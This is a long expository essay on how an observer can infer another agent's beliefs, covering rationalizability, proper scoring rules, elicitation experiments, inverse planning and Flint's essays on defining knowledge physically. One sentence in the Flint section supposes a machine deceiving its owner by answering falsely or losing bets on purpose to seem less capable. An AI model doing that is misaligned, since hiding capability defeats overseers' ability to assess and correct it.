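Now suppose there are no cards, and a coin toss decides whether they have to choose the same side or opposite sides. Their hierarchies stay the same, because each possibility still has a probability of 0.5 and this is common knowledge. But if Carol goes left, Bob wins only half the time by going left too, so he expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. Going right is just as bad, and if Carol stays out he is sure to lose 10 by choosing a side, so staying out is the only rationalizable action.

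The hierarchies leave out what each player would learn from knowing the other's type. If Bob has a card and finds out what Carol's is, he knows whether they match. In the coin version, he has nothing like this to find out. Ely and Pęski prove that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every two-player game exactly when they have the same richer hierarchy, made of beliefs about what each player would believe if they knew the other's type.

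Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, get a different result by allowing players more suspicions. A player may think that the other's choice is correlated with the state of the world in a way the type space doesn't include. In the version with the coin, Bob might think that Carol tends to go left when they have to match and right when they don't, in which case he should go left. Every action in the game is then reasonable for every type. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris prove that, under this definition, types with the same hierarchy always have the same reasonable actions.

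So whether play can reveal anything beyond the ordinary hierarchy depends on which suspicions Alice thinks the players might have. Even for ordinary hierarchies, these theorems are about the set of actions that are reasonable for a type, and two types with different sets may still choose the same action. Alice would also have to know the players' payoffs and assume that they are rational, that they are certain of each other's rationality, and so on. Any test of the rest of her model would therefore depend on this assumed response rule.

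### Keeping beliefs that one can't identify

Alice's inability to find out whether Bob's prior is 0.3 or 0.5 doesn't show that he has no prior, so it doesn't justify a sceptic's proposal to replace his beliefs in her model with a table of what he does in each situation. Similarly, two lamps that share a meter each use a definite amount of power, even though the meter shows only the total. Someone who thinks that having beliefs is only a matter of how best to interpret behaviour may reply that if two versions of Bob would act alike in every possible situation, there is no further fact about which beliefs are the real ones. McGregor and colleagues leave open whether a "true" agent needs something more than the right behaviour. The umbrella examples don't settle this either, since versions of Bob who carry umbrellas on the same days might still bet differently or answer Alice's questions differently.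 If Bob has a belief that never affects anything he does, Alice may have to look inside his head to find it.

A belief variable can also be useful when its exact values are unknown. The sceptic's table lists what Bob does with the present forecast, but Alice can't use it to predict what he would do with a different one. If the forecast's accuracy fell to 55%, the Bob with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2 would start taking an umbrella even after "dry", and so would the Bob with a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. Alice can make this prediction without knowing which Bob she is dealing with, and she can check it.

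She also doesn't need to know which Bob he is to learn about the weather from him. With the present forecast, the probability of rain given an umbrella is 0.39 in both cases.

The difference matters if Alice wants to advise Bob. He has missed the forecast and is about to take his umbrella, and she has rainfall records showing that it rains on 30% of days like this. If his prior is already 0.3, he is taking the umbrella because he hates getting wet, and the records won't change his mind. If his prior is 0.5 and his threshold is 0.4, the records should lower his credence to 0.3, and he will leave the umbrella at home. Showing him the records therefore lets her distinguish two explanations that she could never have told apart by watching him, provided she is right about how he would respond to the records.

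## Reports, bets and choices as measurements of belief

Alice could ask Bob how likely he thinks rain is. Answering is an action, like picking up an umbrella, so she needs a response rule for it too. The simplest rule is that he says exactly what he believes. Under that rule, if he says "30%", she can conclude that his credence is 0.3, which she could not learn from seeing whether he takes an umbrella. But he might instead round his answer to the nearest 10%, or say "50%" to avoid thinking about the question.

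Researchers have measured beliefs using bets, stated probabilities and the paths people take past buildings. Each method assumes a response rule, which links what people believe to what they say or do. Researchers can sometimes check the rule by testing it on people who have just been told the probability, or by seeing whether a rival rule fits people's behaviour better.

### Bets and scores

De Finetti used betting prices to measure credences. Suppose Bob names a price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Alice then decides whether to buy a ticket from him or sell him one at that price. If his credence is 0.3, he should name 30p. At a higher price he expects to lose if she sells, and at a lower price he expects to lose if she buys. But if he is sure that she wants to sell, he will name a price below 30p to get a bargain.

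A scoring rule avoids this problem because Bob has no opponent. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 that one should judge weather forecasts by their squared errors. To turn this into a payment, Alice asks Bob for a probability *q* and gives him

1 − (1 − *q*)² if it rains, and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't.

If Bob's credence in rain is *p*, he expects to receive

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

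His report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers his expected score otherwise, so he does best by reporting his credence. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

This would distinguish the two Bobs who always carried umbrellas on the same days. On a day when both have missed the forecast, the Bob whose prior is 0.3 expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.3 and 0.75 from reporting 0.5. The Bob whose prior is 0.5 expects 0.71 from reporting 0.3 and 0.75 from reporting 0.5. Each should therefore report his true prior, although a report that is off by 0.1 lowers his expected score by only 0.01.

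The derivation assumes that Bob wants the highest expected score. If he dislikes risk, he may prefer to report something closer to 0.5, because a report of exactly 0.5 earns him 0.75 whatever the weather. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) proposed paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead. In the quadratic version, Alice draws a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob wins if his squared error is smaller than that number. His chance of winning then equals his expected score above, so as long as he prefers winning to losing, he should report his credence, however he feels about risk.

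### When money is worth more on a wet day

Both rules also assume that a reward is worth the same to Bob in any weather. Suppose he needs taxis when it rains, so a unit of score is worth 7/3 as much to him on a wet day. He now chooses *q* to maximise

(7/3) × *p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *q*²]

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

*q* = (7/3)*p* / [(7/3)*p* + (1 − *p*)]

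When *p* is 0.3, both (7/3)*p* and 1 − *p* equal 0.7, so Bob reports 0.5. This report best serves his interests, and an honest Bob whose credence is 0.5 would give the same one.

Alice can't detect the distortion by collecting more reports. The taxis multiply the odds Bob reports by 7/3 every time, so he reports 0.8 after a "wet" forecast and 0.2 after a "dry" one, just as an honest Bob with a prior of 0.5 would. Rewarding him with chances of a prize doesn't help either if the prize is worth 7/3 as much to him when it rains as when it stays dry.

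The economist Edi Karni described another method in 2009. Bob states a number, and Alice draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1. If his number is at least *r*, he gets a ticket that wins a prize if it rains. Otherwise he gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability *r*. He should normally state his credence, because he prefers the rain ticket when *r* is below it and the lottery ticket when *r* is above it. But if his credence is 0.3 and the prize is worth 7/3 to him when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, the rain ticket is worth 0.3 × 7/3 = 0.7 and the lottery ticket is worth *r* × (0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.4*r*. These are equal at *r* = 0.5, so he states 0.5 again.

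Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) how general the problem is. In their example, the exchange rate between dollars and yen depends on the state of the world. Two analysts will infer different credences from the same person's choices if one assumes that a dollar is worth the same to that person in every state and the other assumes this about a yen.

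The rain example works the same way with pounds and taxi tokens. Suppose a token is worth £7 to Bob if it rains and £3 if it doesn't, while a pound is worth the same to him in any weather. His credence in rain is 0.3, so he pays 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. A ticket that pays one token if it rains is worth 0.3 × £7 = £2.10 to him, and a token he gets whatever happens is worth £2.10 + 0.7 × £3 = £4.20, so he will pay half a token for that ticket. Alice therefore gets a credence of 0.3 if she counts in pounds and 0.5 if she counts in tokens, and both accounts predict all his bets correctly. Savage's theory gives each person a single probability function only because it assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state.

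In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested supplementing people's ordinary choices with their preferences under hypothetical probabilities. Alice could ask Bob what he would report if he knew that the probability of rain was 0.5. If he says 0.7, she can infer that rewards are worth 7/3 as much to him in the rain as in dry weather, and correct his actual report from 0.5 to 0.3. This works only if Bob can predict his own choices in an imagined situation. Alice could instead ask him about rain in a city he never visits, where he has nothing at stake, but that would measure a different belief.

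### Do scores produce truthful reports?

Laboratory experiments can avoid the taxi problem by asking about coloured urns, which don't matter to participants outside the laboratory. Researchers can also tell participants the correct probability and see whether they repeat it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) used this method to test the binarized scoring rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*.

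A computer picked either a red urn or a blue urn. Participants learned the probability that it had picked the red one, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, and then reported how likely they thought red was. They did this in ten rounds, for a chance at an $8 prize. Danz and colleagues counted a report as false if it differed at all from the stated probability. About sixty students took part in each version of the experiment. All participants were told that an accurate report gives the best chance of winning, but what else they learned about the payment varied by version.

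| Further information about the payment | False reports | False reports when the probability wasn't 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The false-report rate nearly doubled, although people who understood the incentives better should have been more truthful if the incentives had worked as intended. In another version, participants started with no numerical information but after each round saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Their false-report rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

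With full information, reports tended to move towards 0.5. Suppose the urn is red with probability 0.8 and blue otherwise. A truthful report wins with probability 0.96 if the urn is red and 0.36 if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these chances to 0.91 and 0.51. The overall chance falls only from 0.84 to 0.83, and someone who doesn't weight the two chances by the probability of each urn may think it worth losing 0.05 on red to gain 0.15 on blue. One participant noticed that reporting 0.5 gives a 0.75 chance of the prize with either urn, and mostly reported that. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the false reports, because a separate measure of it didn't predict who made them.

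Some participants may not have believed the probabilities they were given, in which case a "false" report could have been sincere. But the probabilities were the same in every version, so such doubts don't explain why the extra information made so much difference. Danz and colleagues also showed people the pairs of winning chances without mentioning beliefs, and most still didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance. The older quadratic rule did no better in an online test, with 39.2% false reports when participants had the numbers and 25.6% when they didn't. In their *Replication Report*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, without running a new experiment.

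The average distortion was moderate. Danz and colleagues fitted a simple model in which reports moved about 15% of the way to 0.5 when the true probability was 0.3 or 0.7, and 29% of the way when it was 0.2 or 0.8. At that rate, a credence of 0.3 produces a report of 0.33 on average, which is easy to tell from 0.5, though a single report may not be.

Even a moderate distortion can hide differences between groups. A 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men were more likely than women to enter a competition in adding numbers, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated it using the binarized rule. Without numerical information about the payment, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the information, the gap was 4 points, which could easily have been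 chance, and confidence no longer seemed to explain any of the difference in who competed.

One possible repair is to measure the response rule and undo it. Alice could ask Bob about urns with known probabilities, see how he distorts them, and correct his reports about rain accordingly. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed such a correction in 2009. The correction should work best if Bob distorts his reports in a regular way. Danz and colleagues tried but failed to recover the gap in confidence from the distorted reports about the competition.

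### An expert's report as data

If Alice only wants to know about the weather, she may not need Bob's credence at all. In 1974 the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed that someone who consults an expert should treat the expert's stated probability as data. Simon French, Christian Genest and Mark Schervish developed the approach in the 1980s. Alice specifies how likely Bob is to give each report *r* before a rainy afternoon and before a dry one, and then applies Bayes' theorem:

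odds on rain after the report = odds before × P(report *r* given rain) / P(report *r* given no rain)

Suppose her records show that Bob says "63%" before 60% of rainy afternoons and 30% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so when he says "63%", her odds of rain go from 3:7 to 6:7 and her credence rises to 0.46. She doesn't have to decide whether he is overconfident, careless or lying. The calculation would be the same if he named a colour instead of a number, as long as she knew how often he named it in each kind of weather. She can check those frequencies by keeping records, even though she can't observe his beliefs.

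Alice may not know enough to give a probability for every possible report. Genest and Schervish asked what she can do if she specifies only the report she expects from Bob on average. Under their consistency condition, her new credence has to be a linear function of his report:

her new credence = her prior + λ × (his report − the average report she expected)

λ depends on how closely his reports correlate with the weather. For the honest Bob with a prior of 0.5, who always sees the forecast, the average report is 0.43 and λ is 0.89. When he reports 0.8, her credence rises to 0.3 + 0.89 × (0.8 − 0.43) = 0.63, which is the correct value. For the Bob who shares her prior but has confused the icons in his app, λ is −1, so a higher report from him makes her think rain less likely.

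When Alice hears from a second expert, her credence should depend on whether the two experts used the same information. Suppose Bob and Carol both start from Alice's prior and both report 0.63. If they read independent forecasts, each "wet" forecast multiplies the odds on rain by four, so Alice's odds go from 3:7 to 48:7 and her credence should be 0.87. If they read the same forecast, Carol's report adds nothing to Bob's, and Alice's credence should be 0.63. Treating the reports as independent in the second case would count one forecast twice. If ten people reported after reading the same forecast, this mistake would make her practically certain of rain on the basis of a forecast that is wrong one time in five.

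Averaging the two reports gives 0.63 in both cases, which is too low if the forecasts were independent. Multiplying the two reported odds of 12:7 gives a credence of 0.75, which is wrong in both cases. Each report already includes the shared prior, so multiplying the odds counts the prior twice.

If Alice doesn't know whether Bob and Carol use the same forecast, she can include both possibilities in her model. Suppose she gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability that Bob and Carol both report 0.63 is 0.38 if they share a forecast and 0.22 if they don't. Her credence in rain should then be (0.24 + 0.192) / (0.38 + 0.22) = 0.72. Their agreement also raises her probability that they share a forecast from 0.5 to 0.63, because people with the same source agree more often.

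### Reading beliefs from movement

Sometimes Alice can only watch what another agent does. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people use a model of planning to predict what somebody with certain goals would do, and then use Bayes' theorem to infer a person's goals from what that person did.

Inverse planning needs a response rule that allows for mistakes. A common choice makes the probability of an act proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. In the example where Bob loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting wet, a β of 2 means he takes the umbrella 99% of the time after "wet", 73% when he has seen nothing and 26% after "dry". He usually does what is best for him, and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

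Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the method to beliefs. In their main example, a student leaves his office to get lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots for the trucks. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean truck. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it behind the building, although the Mexican truck never appears.

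The model reaches this conclusion by considering many combinations of initial beliefs and desires. For each one, it works out what the student can see at every point on his path, updates his beliefs by conditioning, and calculates how likely he is to take each step. For a single step, the calculation is

P(beliefs, desires, what he sees, situation given his act) is proportional to
P(act given new belief and desires) × P(new belief given old belief and what he sees) × P(what he sees given the situation) × P(old belief, desires and situation)

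The first factor is the response rule, and the second is the rule for revising beliefs.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of such walks and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues left out five of their original 78 scenarios because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the results don't cover the cases where the response rule is most doubtful.

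The first experiment also tested simpler models. One assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, and another that he doesn't mind how far he walks. Both predicted desires fairly well (correlations of 0.72 and 0.75) but beliefs hardly at all (−0.02 and 0.10). A third model left out mental states and used only which truck the student moved towards. It predicted beliefs about as well as the full model did (0.77), but desires less well (0.62). The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people need a model of planning to judge beliefs.

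The second experiment is more convincing on this point. The 176 participants saw only a map and the student's path, and had to infer where three food carts were. They knew which carts he preferred, and that his two favourites might be closed. If he looked at the north cart, then the west one, and then returned to the north, they concluded that his favourite was in the west but closed, and that his second choice was in the north. Across 19 paths, the full model's predictions correlated with their judgements at 0.91, compared with between 0.46 and 0.63 for the three simpler models.

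A path, like an umbrella, doesn't determine beliefs and desires separately. The student might think the Mexican truck is probably there and like it a little better than the Korean one, or think it's unlikely to be there and like it much better. The model can still estimate both beliefs and desires because it starts from roughly even priors over them. With different priors, Alice would get different estimates from the same path.

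These correlations also measure agreement between the model and the observers. The student in the animation was a triangle with no beliefs, so the observers' judgements couldn't be checked against real ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect others to be rational even when they aren't. If Alice shares that tendency, her judgements about Bob could match the model's perfectly and still be wrong.

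### Putting beliefs into words

People usually describe beliefs with words such as "might" and "likely" rather than numbers. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2025), added a theory of sentences about belief to inverse planning. They ask how seeing somebody bring an umbrella makes it more plausible that the person believes it might rain. Their program uses a language model to translate each sentence into a formula about credences, then calculates how well the person's behaviour supports that formula.

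Each word in the formulas has a threshold, which Ying and colleagues fitted to people's judgements. "Might" requires a credence of at least 0.2, "likely" 0.7, "believes" 0.75 and "must" 0.95. With these thresholds, a Bob who shares Alice's prior thinks it might rain when he has missed the forecast. After "wet", his credence is 0.63, which is still too low for him to think rain is likely, while the Bob who started from 0.5 does think so because his credence is 0.8. An honest yes-or-no answer to "Is rain likely?" could distinguish the two if both used "likely" with this threshold. However, the thresholds come from a computer game about finding keys, and Ying and colleagues suspect that people adjust them to the context.

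In the game, a player looks for keys hidden in boxes to unlock doors and reach a gem. Forty-two people watched the player and wrote sentences about what the player believed at that moment or had believed at the start. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings. A version in which the player always knew where the keys were reached 0.10, and one in which the player moved towards the gem without planning to fetch keys reached 0.40. The best general-purpose AI model in the comparison, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, reached 0.52.

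People's ratings changed with the evidence. When the player walked away from box 3, people became more confident that the player believed it was empty. When the player found nothing in box 2 and headed back towards box 3, they became less confident of this. They also lowered their ratings, though by less, for the sentence that the player had *initially* believed box 3 was empty, perhaps because the player might only have thought that box 2 was a better bet.

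Such experiments tell people which belief to consider. In ordinary conversation, a speaker first has to choose one of the countless things that the other person believes. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, showed 41 people a similar game and asked them to rank three descriptions of the player's beliefs by which they would most naturally give. The researchers compared three possible reasons for the rankings:

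- Accuracy is the probability that the description is true, given what the player has done.
- Informativity is how much the description would tell a listener who can see the game but hasn't drawn any conclusions from the player's moves.
- Causal relevance is high if the player would probably have made the same moves with this belief and different ones without it. The measure also takes account of how expected the belief was.

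Causal relevance correlated with the average rankings at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for accuracy, 0.43 for informativity and 0.68 for those two combined. For example, if the player walks to box 1, people prefer to say that the player thinks the key is in box 1, even if it is more certain that the player knows box 2 is empty. Accuracy was at a disadvantage in this test because Ying and colleagues had chosen only plausible descriptions. They also fitted the weights in their formulas to the same rankings they were trying to explain.

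When Carol tells Alice "Bob thinks it's going to rain", she may be explaining why Bob has an umbrella, not reporting his credence. If Alice has seen the umbrella herself, she would then count it twice by treating Carol's remark as further evidence.

### How many steps people expect of each other

Asking people about higher-order beliefs is awkward, because few can readily answer "How likely does Bob think it is that Carol expects Dave to be rational?" Terri Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, inferred such beliefs from choices in a ring of four players, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. The last player has one action that is best whatever the others do.

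A simplified version of Kneeland's game has two actions instead of three. Dave prefers the park to the cinema wherever the others go. Carol wants to go where Dave goes, Bob where Carol goes, and Alice where Bob goes. In a second game, Dave prefers the cinema and nobody else's payoffs change. If Carol also switches to the cinema, she has presumably looked at Dave's payoffs and expects him to act on them. For Bob to switch, he has to expect Carol to reason this way, and for Alice to switch, she has to expect Bob to expect this of Carol.

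Each participant played all four positions in both games. Kneeland estimated that 93% were rational, meaning that they chose correctly as Dave. The estimate fell to 71% for those who also believed that others were rational, 44% for those who also believed that others believed in others' rationality, and 22% for those who went at least one step further.

Under the response rule here, people don't react to a change in payoffs that is too far round the ring for them to think about. Many earlier studies of strategic reasoning needed a stronger assumption about what a player who didn't think about others would do, such as choose at random. The rule still doesn't explain why somebody stops following the chain. If Alice doesn't switch, she may be unable to follow it as far as Dave, or she may follow it easily but doubt that Bob can.

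These estimates suggest that Alice shouldn't assume by default that Bob has an unlimited hierarchy of beliefs about rationality. But they come from one kind of game, and Bob may think further ahead when he plays chess or knows his opponent well.

### Asking instead of inferring

The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that his profession relied too much on inferring beliefs from choices. Economists who study why young people go to university, for example, see who enrols but not what they expect to earn. A student may not enrol because he doesn't care about money or because he doesn't expect a degree to raise his earnings. To infer preferences from enrolment, researchers therefore have to assume what students expect, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions from the same data.

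Manski proposed asking people for their expectations as percentages and using the answers together with their choices. Many economists had distrusted such questions because they thought what people do is more reliable than what they say. Manski replied that choices alone don't reveal beliefs when several combinations of beliefs and preferences would explain the same choices, and that people in surveys had been willing and able to answer in percentages.

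Alice learns much more from Bob's report and his choice together than from either alone. Suppose Bob has missed the forecast, says that the chance of rain is 30%, and takes his umbrella. If his answer is honest, his threshold for taking it must be below 0.3, so he minds getting wet quite a lot. If he had said 50%, his threshold could be 0.4. With both the report and the choice, Alice can learn about his prior or his threshold without having to assume the other.

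An unpaid question also avoids the taxi problem, because Bob gains nothing by shifting his answer towards rain, but it gives him no reward for thinking carefully. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared simple unpaid questions with the binarized rule and a method similar to Karni's in an online experiment. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, the methods that are better in theory didn't always produce better data. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which payment improved reports, so whether to pay may depend on the task and on how much people learn about the payment.

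People answering survey questions tend to round probabilities to multiples of five or ten, and some say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. If Bob does this, his "50%" could come from a credence of 0.5 or from not having thought about the weather. Alice could ask whether he thinks rain and no rain are equally likely or is just unsure. She can also check whether his answers change after a forecast and whether he takes his umbrella more often when he gives a higher number. She can learn very little about his credence from an answer that never changes and has no connection with what he does, even if he gives it sincerely.

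## Whether internal states can take the place of behaviour

Alice can infer Bob's credence in rain from his umbrella, bets or spoken answers only if she has a response rule for them. She might hope to do without such a rule by examining his brain. If some pattern there were his credence in rain, she could read it even on a day when he stayed in bed and said nothing.

She would still need a way to tell which pattern it was. In the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), Flint looks for a test that would work on any physical object. In the first essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), the example is a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points at one region and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what this claim means at the level of physics, without assuming that any part of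 the container is an agent or a computer.

He has a practical reason for leaving behaviour out. He would want to know if his robot vacuum cleaner had learned a lot about human psychology. He could question it or offer it bets, but a machine that was deceiving him might give false answers or lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent than it was.

### Four definitions of knowledge

Flint first proposes that a region contains knowledge if it resembles its surroundings. A paper chart has the same shape as the coast, and the resemblance improves as the navigator adds to it. But the same chart could be a file in a computer's memory, where nothing is shaped like a coast, and nobody could find the resemblance by examining the memory chips at a single moment.

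The second proposal uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In Alice's table, there are 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether it rains, and the forecast removes 0.24 of them. This measure doesn't depend on how a computer stores its data. One could put an object in many places in the container, let a computer find it with a camera each time, and check whether the computer's state varies with the object's position.

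Unfortunately, the light that reaches the camera also falls on the computer's case and disturbs a few electrons, so the case acquires information about the object too. By the same reasoning, a rock orbiting the Earth acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs. One reader of the series replied that these disturbances also depend on countless other things. If you add an unknown random number to a message, you may learn nothing about the message from the result, and the disturbances in the case may be just as useless to anyone who doesn't know what else affected them. This reply weakens the example, but it makes the amount of knowledge in the case depend on what the person examining it already knows.

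More importantly for Alice, she can learn from mutual information that Bob's state depends on the weather, but not what he believes about it. If Bob always reads the forecast, his credence carries 0.24 bits about the rain. It carries exactly the same amount if he has confused the icons in his app, although he then expects rain on the wrong days.

In his third proposal, Flint counts only information at a digital level of description. Such a description groups a system's physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but an engineer needs to know only whether the cell is "high" or "low". Stray marks on the computer's case don't show up at this level, so they no longer count.

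A computer that records everything its camera sees does count, but its score is too high. Suppose a second computer uses the same images to work out how the people in them behave, then deletes the images. It has less information than the first, because calculation can't add information about the outside world. Yet Flint would be much more worried to find the second computer in his vacuum cleaner. Similarly, when the Bob who received pressure readings finished his calculation, he gained no new information about the weather, but the calculation changed what he could do.

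The fourth proposal in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) defines knowledge by its effect on action. As a system acquires knowledge, its actions become increasingly suited to one state of the world. For example, a computer searching for a satellite might have only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer has about the same chance of succeeding wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, it will almost certainly succeed if the satellite is where the computer calculated, and fail if the satellite is anywhere else.

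This suggests an experiment in which a computer-driven go-kart is entering a right turn and the experimenter magically changes the turn to a left. If the computer has been planning for a right turn, it will now drive worse than if it had approached a left turn all along. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, so the switch doesn't affect how well it drives. Giving this go-kart a device that records everything wouldn't change that, so the recordings no longer count as knowledge.

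### The ship that sinks

The fourth proposal fails in the case of a ship that charts a coast and sinks before anyone uses the chart. Nobody's actions depend on the chart, so by this definition the crew accumulated no knowledge. But someone on board could have watched them draw an accurate chart. Flint thinks it would be strange to say the chart wasn't knowledge just because nobody used it.

To address the possible reply that the ship could have survived, Flint imagines it sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it, though nobody on board knows this. The crew still seem to be learning about the coast.

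Suppose Bob reads "wet" at noon and then sleeps until evening. His credence in rain rises to 0.63, but he never decides whether to take an umbrella. I think this example refutes any definition that requires knowledge to affect what somebody actually does.

This is much less of a problem for a definition based on what people would do. A glass that is never dropped can still be fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, the crew would have steered by their chart if they had sailed that coast again, and would have steered differently if they had drawn it differently. Alice's response rule is already of this kind, because it covers every credence Bob might have when he leaves the house, whether or not he leaves.

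The certainty of the storm does create a technical difficulty. If "the ship survives" has probability 0, Alice can't condition on it to calculate how the crew would then use the chart, because she would have to divide by zero. She has to specify their response separately, as she would when filling in a table in a Bayesian network. She could find out what to enter by watching other crews with other charts.

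It is harder to say whose actions count. A clever enough scientist might reconstruct human history from the marks on the orbiting rock, and would act differently if the marks were different. If that scientist's actions count, the rock contains knowledge after all. One commenter suggested that people think of a chart as knowledge because they expect sailors to be able to read it. Another pointed out that someone could retrieve the go-kart's recorder as easily as board the ship, and thought the main difference was how much calculation is needed before the contents are useful.

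On this view, knowledge is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Flint wasn't satisfied with that. He imagined an alien object inscribed with deep facts about the universe, in a form any intelligent species could decode, and asked whether there was really no objective difference between it and an ordinary rock. He ended the series without a definition of knowledge.

What an internal state represents depends on who reads it, but this is less of a problem for Alice. She wants to know what Bob believes, so the relevant reader is Bob. If he has the forecast in a sealed letter in his pocket, it doesn't affect his credence until he opens the letter.

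### Information as a limit on choice

In a comment on the same essay, Wentworth proposed a model that doesn't require saying what information is made of. The agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, subject to constraints, rather than receiving information and then choosing an action, as is normally imagined. One constraint is that the agent must choose the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. For example, a medieval smith who wants to treat two kinds of iron differently can't do so if they look the same to him. If someone gives him a note whose symbol depends on which kind he has, the constraint disappears.

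Bob faces four combinations of weather and forecast. With no constraint, he could choose separately in each whether to take an umbrella, which gives him 16 plans. If he sees only the forecast, he must do the same thing in both states where the forecast is "wet" and the same thing in both where it is "dry", which leaves four plans. If he sees nothing, he can only plan to always take it or never take it.

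We can also calculate what the information is worth to him. Suppose, as before, that he loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting wet.

| What Bob can distinguish | Possible plans | Best plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Always take the umbrella | 1.00 |
| "wet" from "dry" | 4 | Take it after "wet" | 0.68 |
| Everything | 16 | Take it when it rains | 0.30 |

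The chart gives the doomed ship's crew more plans to choose from, such as turning north at the second headland, even though the storm stops them from carrying any out. If the crew can't read the marks on a rock, those marks give them no new plans.

However, the constraint describes only Bob's information partition. The Bobs with priors of 0.3 and 0.5 have the same four plans after seeing the same forecasts. To find out their credences, Alice would have to know which plan each Bob prefers at various stakes, so she would still need to rely on their behaviour.

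### Reading a belief from how a state changes

A different approach is to look at how the agent's internal state responds to evidence. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when one can consistently describe a physical system as holding and revising beliefs. They start with a machine that has a set of internal states and a rule for how each input changes the state, possibly at random. An interpretation adds two things:

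- a map that assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden variable, such as the weather
- a model of how the hidden variable changes and how it produces the machine's inputs.

The interpretation is consistent if the assigned beliefs always change as Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose the hidden variable *h* stays fixed, and an input *s* moves the machine from state *m* to state *m′*. If ψ(*h* given *m*) is the probability the map assigns to *h* in state *m*, the condition is

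ψ(*h* given *m′*) = ψ(*h* given *m*) × P(*s* given *h*) / P(*s* according to the beliefs at *m*)

The condition applies only to inputs that have positive probability under the interpretation. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine what an agent should believe after receiving an input it considered impossible.

One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation. Suppose Alice finds such a counter in Bob's head. It starts at 0, goes up by one when he reads a "wet" forecast and down by one when he reads a "dry" one. He reads several independent forecasts for the same afternoon, each right four times in five. Alice can read the counter at *n* as odds on rain of

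3:7 multiplied by 4ⁿ

This gives credences of 0.10, 0.30, 0.63 and 0.87 when the counter is at −1, 0, 1 and 2. These are consistent, because each "wet" forecast raises the counter by one and should multiply the odds by four.

The condition excludes some readings. Alice can't assign credences of 0.30, 0.63 and 0.30 to the counter at 0, 1 and 2, because the first "wet" forecast would then count in favour of rain and the second against it. She also can't describe a device that stores only the latest forecast as gradually gathering evidence about one afternoon, because a second "wet" forecast doesn't change its state. She could describe it as tracking weather that changes independently every day, since yesterday's forecast would then be irrelevant and the device could safely discard it.

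But many readings of the counter remain.

| Reading | Credence in rain at −1 | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.3, forecasts right 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Prior 0.5, forecasts right 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Prior 0.3, forecasts wrong 80% of the time | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Prior 0.3, forecasts unrelated to the weather | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

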